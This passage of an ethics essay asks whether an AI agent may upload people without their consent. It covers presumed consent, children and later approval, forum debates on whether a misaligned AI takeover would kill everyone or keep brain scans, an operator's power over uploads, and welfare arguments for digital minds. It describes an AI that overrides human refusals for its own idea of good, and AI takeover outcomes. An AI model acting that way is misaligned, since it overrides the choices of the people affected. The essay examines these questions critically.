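That is less reassuring than it sounds, because forced conversion in such stories doesn't require anyone to argue for it on a forum first. It comes from an agent that pursues a goal like preventing harm and gives too little weight to a refusal. Lawrence, who built Prime Intellect, didn't set out to convert anyone.

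The objection to force also doesn't depend on thinking that uploading is death. The man who was happy to describe uploading as the death of one body opposed destructively scanning people without their agreement, because it overrides their wishes and informed choices about how they exist. He said that denying destructive scanning to people who want it does the same.

### When nobody can ask

Doctors sometimes treat people without asking. If an unconscious patient will die without surgery and nobody knows of any refusal, surgeons operate, presuming he would agree. The presumption is reasonable because almost everyone would agree to surgery in that situation.

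Suppose Hayworth's patient arrives unconscious, and only the converting agent can do anything for him. The agent can't presume his consent from general opinion, because even people who have studied uploading disagree about whether a person survives it. The agent would need evidence of what this man wanted, such as a contract to have his body frozen, or something he once told his wife.

If there is no such evidence, converting him risks the less serious mistake. Leaving him to die takes away his only chance if he would have said yes, while converting him when he would have said no doesn't shorten his life, because he was dying anyway. It does create someone who remembers opposing uploading and may be appalled to find himself at home with the dead man's wife. The agent would also have to be confident that the simulated life would be decent. Even so, presumed consent is more plausible here than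 in any other case of conversion without agreement.

Presumed consent applies only when nobody can ask the person in time. An agent therefore can't extend this exception to everyone on the grounds that we are all slowly dying. If Maya is asleep, the agent can ask her when she wakes. The exception also doesn't apply to anyone who has already refused.

Children can't give valid consent to something this serious. Parents normally decide for them, and courts can overrule parents who refuse a child a life-saving transfusion. Parents and courts both rely on a rough agreement about what is good for children. That agreement is missing when experts disagree about whether the child would survive conversion. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults shouldn't close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them. Unless a girl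 of eight is dying, the agent should wait, because she can still choose to upload at 20 and a destructive scan can't be undone.

Waiting is harder if her parents want to upload now, because they would either leave her behind or pressure her to come too. The agent could reasonably tell them that they have to wait until she has grown up. Rachel, the girl in the pony story who runs away from an abusive mother, is a more difficult case. But her most urgent need is a safe home, and an agent that can build Equestria could find her one on Earth.

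### Can the upload consent afterwards?

The agent might convert Maya first and then ask the upload to approve. Her approval might be good evidence that she has benefited, but it would come too late to be consent. Consent gives people control over what others do to them, and nobody can control what has already happened. If a neighbour takes Maya's car without asking, she can later decide not to mind, but he still took it without permission.

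The agent would do no better to act on a correct prediction that she will approve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that algorithms will one day identify patients who refuse a treatment they would later be glad to have had. If that were enough to override a refusal, a refusal would count only if the patient would still object after the treatment, and the agent would have a reason to make sure that the patient didn't object by then.

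It also matters who is giving the approval. If the upload is Maya, she can forgive the agent, but if she is someone new, she is more like an heir who forgives a murderer on behalf of the victim whose money she inherited. In *The non painless upload*, a forum discussion of an upload procedure that is agonising for the original, someone imagines the uploads creating a holiday to honour the sacrifice and admits that it "sounds kinda self-serving". The uploads might be sincere, but the people who suffered would not be there to take part.

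## Is conversion better than being killed, stored or left alone?

An agent that converts people without asking wrongs them, but it may still benefit them if they would otherwise have died. Whether conversion benefits them therefore depends on the alternative. People who study the dangers of AI have argued about this because they disagree about what an AI would do with humanity after taking over the world.

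### Has an AI that keeps brain scans killed everyone?

MIRI (2024), a research institute that wants governments to shut down the development of frontier AI, published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on 29 May that year. According to the post, building misaligned AI that is smarter than humans "will kill everyone, including their children". (Misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what people want.)

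In comments on the forum LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research objected to the word "everyone". He thinks an AI takeover would have a substantial chance of killing at least a billion people, but a less than 50% chance of killing literally all humans, because the AI might care about people very slightly or might spare them as part of a bargain with other powerful agents. He also doubted that MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky believes in literal extinction, since Yudkowsky sometimes mentions people being "stored and sold to aliens a billion years later".

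Greenblatt and MIRI's staff hardly disagree about whether stored people count as survivors. If an AI killed all humans and sold scans of some of their brains, Greenblatt would accept "killing literally everyone" as a description, though he would sometimes want a caveat. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, distinguishes people who are biologically alive from people who are "information-theoretically revivable", meaning that enough information about their brains remains to rebuild their minds. He says MIRI wouldn't be comfortable with its slogan if it expected AI to leave a few people biologically alive, but stored scans don't trouble him in the same way.

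The main disagreement is over whether an AI that kept scans of people would also keep them alive. Greenblatt argues that an AI willing to spend resources on scans could leave people alive with few additional resources. He thinks keeping a reasonable share of humanity alive and happy would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, and probably less than a billionth. This is plausible in the long run. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a millionth of that output is about 2,200 times the sunlight the Earth receives now, and a billionth is about twice what it receives now. If people ended up as uploads, Greenblatt says, either they preferred it or keeping them alive took too many resources. He finds the second explanation somewhat implausible.

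Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, replied that an AI would almost certainly have a better way to achieve any goal than running "Matrix-like human body farms". Another commenter answered that she had missed the point, because the AI would be keeping people because it cared about them and wouldn't need to find them useful.

Greenblatt's argument is strong if the AI scans people for their own sake, but weaker if it wants scans to sell, because it then has no particular reason to spare the people once it has scanned them. Sparing people may also require the AI to give up more early on than later. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, a forum post about preserving brains, describes an AI that boils the oceans to run power plants while it turns the Earth into self-replicating probes. To spare people, that AI would have to keep the Earth cool enough to live on while it had no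 other planet to use.

One commenter in the MIRI thread explained why people who agree that an AI might be "a bit nice" can imagine such different futures. In one, the AI stores some human brain states on a hard drive to trade with aliens. In the other, some people die in a violent coup and the rest live under surveillance, perhaps no worse off than before. The commenter expects the average person to find the first much more alarming, and "not necessarily for bad reasons". To someone who cares about humanity's long-term potential, the two look similar because humanity loses almost the whole universe in both. Another participant called even decent lives in a solar system or two an "utter loss scenario". But Maya would never have had the rest of the universe anyway, so a normal life on Earth under AI rule might still be worth 200 units to her, while a scan on a drive is worth nothing to her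 unless somebody runs it.

### Stored, run and run well

Suppose that the agent has scanned Maya and destroyed her body, and that any upload it runs would be her. The table compares the agent's possible next steps with killing her outright (worth 0) and leaving her alone for 40 years (worth 200).

| What happens to the scan | Value to Maya | Compared with being killed | Compared with being left alone |
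|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never runs it | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| It runs for 50 thin years at 2 units | 100 | +100 | −100 |
| It runs for 300 thin years at 2 units | 600 | +600 | +400 |
| It runs for 50 miserable years at −5 units | −250 | −250 | −450 |

The miserable years are a harm by either comparison, so they are worse than death. In the MIRI thread, Kaj Sotala suggested that most reasonable people would consider being kept as a scan, open to "arbitrary cruelties", equivalent to being killed, "or worse". Bensinger pointed out that "killed" and "killed (or worse)" are different claims. For Maya, the difference could be 250 units.

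Whether storage counts as survival may depend on what happens later. If the agent runs the scan after a thousand years, Maya has in effect been unconscious for that time. If it never runs the scan, her life ended when she was scanned. The drive could be identical in both cases, just as a heart stopping during surgery may or may not turn out to be the patient's death.

The chance that anyone will run the scan, and run it well, may be small. Bensinger gives roughly even odds that the AI wouldn't store any brain states in the long term. If it stored them for trade, he puts the chance that it would meet interested aliens, and that a flourishing human civilisation would result, at under 1%. Together, these estimates put the chance of that future at about 0.5% at most. If that future were worth 600 units to Maya, a 0.5% chance of it would be worth 3 units, or about seven months of ordinary life.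 A 1.2% chance of the miserable run would cancel that out. Someone who expects the drive's holder to be cruel could reasonably ask the agent to erase her scan.

If the upload would not be Maya, every entry in the "killed" column becomes zero for her. Even so, a commenter on *Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind*, a forum post that excerpts a book by the philosopher Susan Schneider, wrote that being dead while a superintelligent AI simulated their memories and personality would be the "second-best case scenario". That view makes sense for someone who wants their memories to remain useful or loved.

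### When something worse was coming anyway

The comparative account can give odd results, depending on what would have happened to Maya if the agent had not converted her. Suppose the agent forcibly converts her, giving her the 50 thin years worth 100, and would otherwise have killed her. On this account, the agent has benefited her by 100, because the alternative was its own plan to kill her.

Suppose instead that the agent never meant to kill her, but a rival would have converted her the next morning into an equally good simulated life. Without the first agent's act, her future would still have been worth about 100. So the first agent hasn't harmed her, and neither has the rival, because it never acted. Yet Maya has lost an ordinary life worth 200 and received one worth half as much. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. The usual example is an assassin who shoots someone whom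 a second assassin would have shot a moment later.

One solution is to drop the comparison. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that an act harms someone if it causes them a bad state, such as pain, injury or early death, even if they would have been no better off without it. This gives the right answer about the assassin. It also implies that a surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a life does harm, though the harm may be justified. The view is less helpful about conversion, because people disagree about whether conversion causes a bad state. If it kills Maya, whoever converts her has harmed her. If she survives as a contented upload, anyone who claims she was harmed has to explain what is bad about her state without mentioning the better life she lost.

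Another repair changes what the act is compared with. Alastair Norcross argued that the context of a conversation determines the relevant alternative, so an act can count as harmful in one discussion and not in another. In a discussion of how the agents treated Maya, the natural alternative is that both left her alone, and the result is −100. But if people could leave any danger they liked out of the comparison, a lifeguard who pulled Maya out of the sea might not count as having benefited her, because the alternative could be one in which she was never drowning. A possible restriction is to leave out only dangers that somebody would wrongly create. Identifying harms would then require a theory of right and wrong, so harm could no longer fully explain why an act was wrong.

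Parfit proposed that when several people's acts together leave someone worse off, the group that harms her is the smallest one whose members could have prevented this by all acting differently. If the agent and its rival have both sent machines to Maya's house, they harm her together, even though neither does so alone. This is a good solution when both have acted, but it is awkward when the rival would have acted but never did, because the group then includes a member that did nothing to her. If a single agent had planned to kill Maya, we can assess its conduct as a whole. That conduct harmed her, because she would have had her 200 units if the agent had neither converted her nor planned to kill her.

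One can also say that the agent wronged Maya without harming her, as the surgeon who ignored a written refusal of blood wronged the patient he saved. Ben Bradley went further and suggested that philosophers would do better without the concept of harm.

These answers serve different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. If Maya is deciding whether to hide from the agent, she needs to know what will happen if she succeeds. If a rival will find her tomorrow, hiding gains her a day. If she is deciding whether to thank the agent afterwards, she should also ask what else it could have done. CelestAI prevented a rival's plague, which was a large benefit to everyone. But once it had destroyed the rival, the plague was no longer the alternative to uploading, and CelestAI could have stopped there and left Lars alone.

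### What an operator can do to an upload

Whether conversion beats death also depends on who controls the computer. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg points out that anyone with access to the system can erase or alter an emulation, or copy it without its knowledge, so its personal safety depends on computer security. Because nobody can be sure which emulations feel anything, he recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly.

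"Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm, is written as an encyclopaedia article about the scanned brain of a researcher called Miguel Acevedo. He agrees to the scan but loses control over how it is used. People around the world run copies of him as cheap labour, and the article explains in the same bland tone how to keep them cooperative. Acevedo comes to regret the scan and wants every copy deleted. His consent doesn't help the copies, because he agreed to take part in a scientific achievement, not to have them work for years in warehouses.

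An operator can also change how much an upload experiences in a given time. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. At a thousand times normal speed, a weekend would last almost five and a half years for the upload, and at a million times, an hour would last 114 years. A technician who left Maya's upload alone in an empty room over a weekend could do her terrible harm without meaning to.

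| What the operator can do | What it could mean for Maya | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Copy her | Strangers run other Mayas in worlds she never agreed to | A record of every copy, and penalties for secret ones |
| Pause her | Her brother ages 30 years between two of her sentences | A right to be restarted by an agreed date |
| Edit her | She stops wanting whatever is inconvenient | Independent checks against an earlier version |
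| Speed her up | She spends years alone in a weekend | Limits that count the hours she experiences |
| Confine her | She can't tell anyone what is happening | A line to the outside that the operator can't cut |
| Torture her | Her life becomes worse than death | Unannounced inspections and a stop command she controls |
| Refuse to delete her | Even death is no escape | A stop command that also erases her backups |

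The most useful safeguard is probably the ability to leave. Maya has no body to return to, so leaving would mean moving to a computer that someone else runs, or being deleted if nowhere else is safe. Being able to move would protect her even if she never did, because an operator that could lose her would have some reason to treat her well. But the old operator must not keep a copy, or another Maya would wake up on its computer after the first one left.

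Backups have a similar drawback. If the operator saves Maya every night, she loses at most a day to a hardware fault. But the operator can also restore her from a backup each time she refuses something and try a new argument, and the Maya who finally agrees won't remember having refused before. She would be safer if a third party held her backups and released them only after an accident.

Legal standing would let Maya, or someone acting for her, ask a court to stop the operator. The moral case for granting it rests on two principles that Shulman and Bostrom discuss. Under these principles, two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came into existence. If Maya's upload meets these conditions, converting her does not entitle anyone to treat her as property.

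Copying would complicate Maya's rights. To stop people winning elections by duplicating themselves, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whoever creates copies might have to share their own voting power with them. This is fair if Maya copies herself. But if the operator makes 999 copies of her without permission, the operator should bear the loss of voting power. Otherwise, it could reduce her vote to a thousandth of its weight.

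All of these safeguards require someone who can overrule the operator. A working court can do this when the operator is a company, but not when it is a superintelligence that controls the courts. If a single agent were all-powerful, the protection would have to be part of its goals, or other powerful minds would have to enforce it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to uphold the rules. Maya would have to trust that majority, and whoever designed it, for a very long time.

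### More welfare from the same matter

An agent might justify conversion without mentioning Maya. Shulman and Bostrom argue that, on a wide range of theories of well-being, a given amount of resources could eventually produce far more welfare in digital minds than in biological humans. Digital minds could need fewer resources, run faster, and be free of disease and ageing. Designers could also remove limits that evolution put on pleasure. Evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few seconds in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much. Digital minds could also have preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as wanting only that at least fourteen stars exist.

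Nozick called beings like these "utility monsters". They gain so much from every sacrifice others make that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else for their benefit. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the more neutral term "super-beneficiaries".

Suppose the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. The energy for Maya's remaining 40 years would then support 4,800 years of digital life. If each of those years is worth 2 units, the total is 9,600 units, compared with the 200 she gives up.

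| Who gets the 4,800 years | Change in total welfare | Change for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| New minds get all of them | +9,400 | −200 |
| Maya's upload gets 300 and new minds get 4,500 | +9,400 | +400 |

The total is the same in both rows, so an agent that cares only about the total has no reason to prefer the row in which Maya lives. A larger total therefore doesn't show that she has benefited.

Such an agent would probably choose the first row, because a human upload is unlikely to be the best use of the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of the human cortex processes detailed images, which seems to contribute little to how aware someone is. An emulation of Maya would include all of that, along with her boredom and bad moods. If a purpose-built mind got 5 units from each year and Maya's upload got 2, giving 300 years to Maya instead would lower the total by 900. Shulman and Bostrom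 also expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and replace them with newer ones. Someone who accepts conversion because digital life is efficient therefore has reason to worry about how long the agent will keep running her.

Efficiency can benefit Maya if she herself receives the extra years. Shulman and Bostrom point out that running a mind faster gives more life to somebody who already exists. This matters to people who hold a person-affecting view, which Jan Narveson summed up as "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of that view, people have no duty to create super-beneficiaries and must not create them if this would harm people who already exist. But the strict version also implies that people today have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Most people would therefore prefer a weaker version, which gives existing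 people extra weight without ignoring everybody else.

Maya loses her protection even under the strict view once the new minds exist, because they are then existing people with claims of their own. If she stays biological, she may have to compete with them. Shulman and Bostrom warn that copying could push wages down to what a digital mind needs to survive, which may be too little for a human. A basic income shared equally among a rapidly growing digital population could also fall below what she needs. She might then starve even if an agent left her body and house alone. Being left alone would be worth the full 200 units only if the agent also reserved resources for people who refuse conversion.

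Leaving humans some resources would take very little from digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries (digital minds that gain far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources), and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. For a total utilitarian, the last policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer. The harder problem, in their view, is to stop either side from taking the other's share later.

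Human bodies would add almost nothing to the agent's supply of matter. All the people alive weigh less than a ten-trillionth as much as the Earth, and the Earth makes up about 0.0003% of the solar system's mass. Most of the rest is in the Sun, where it would be harder to use, but an agent with access to other stars could build its computers elsewhere and leave the Earth to anyone who wanted to stay.
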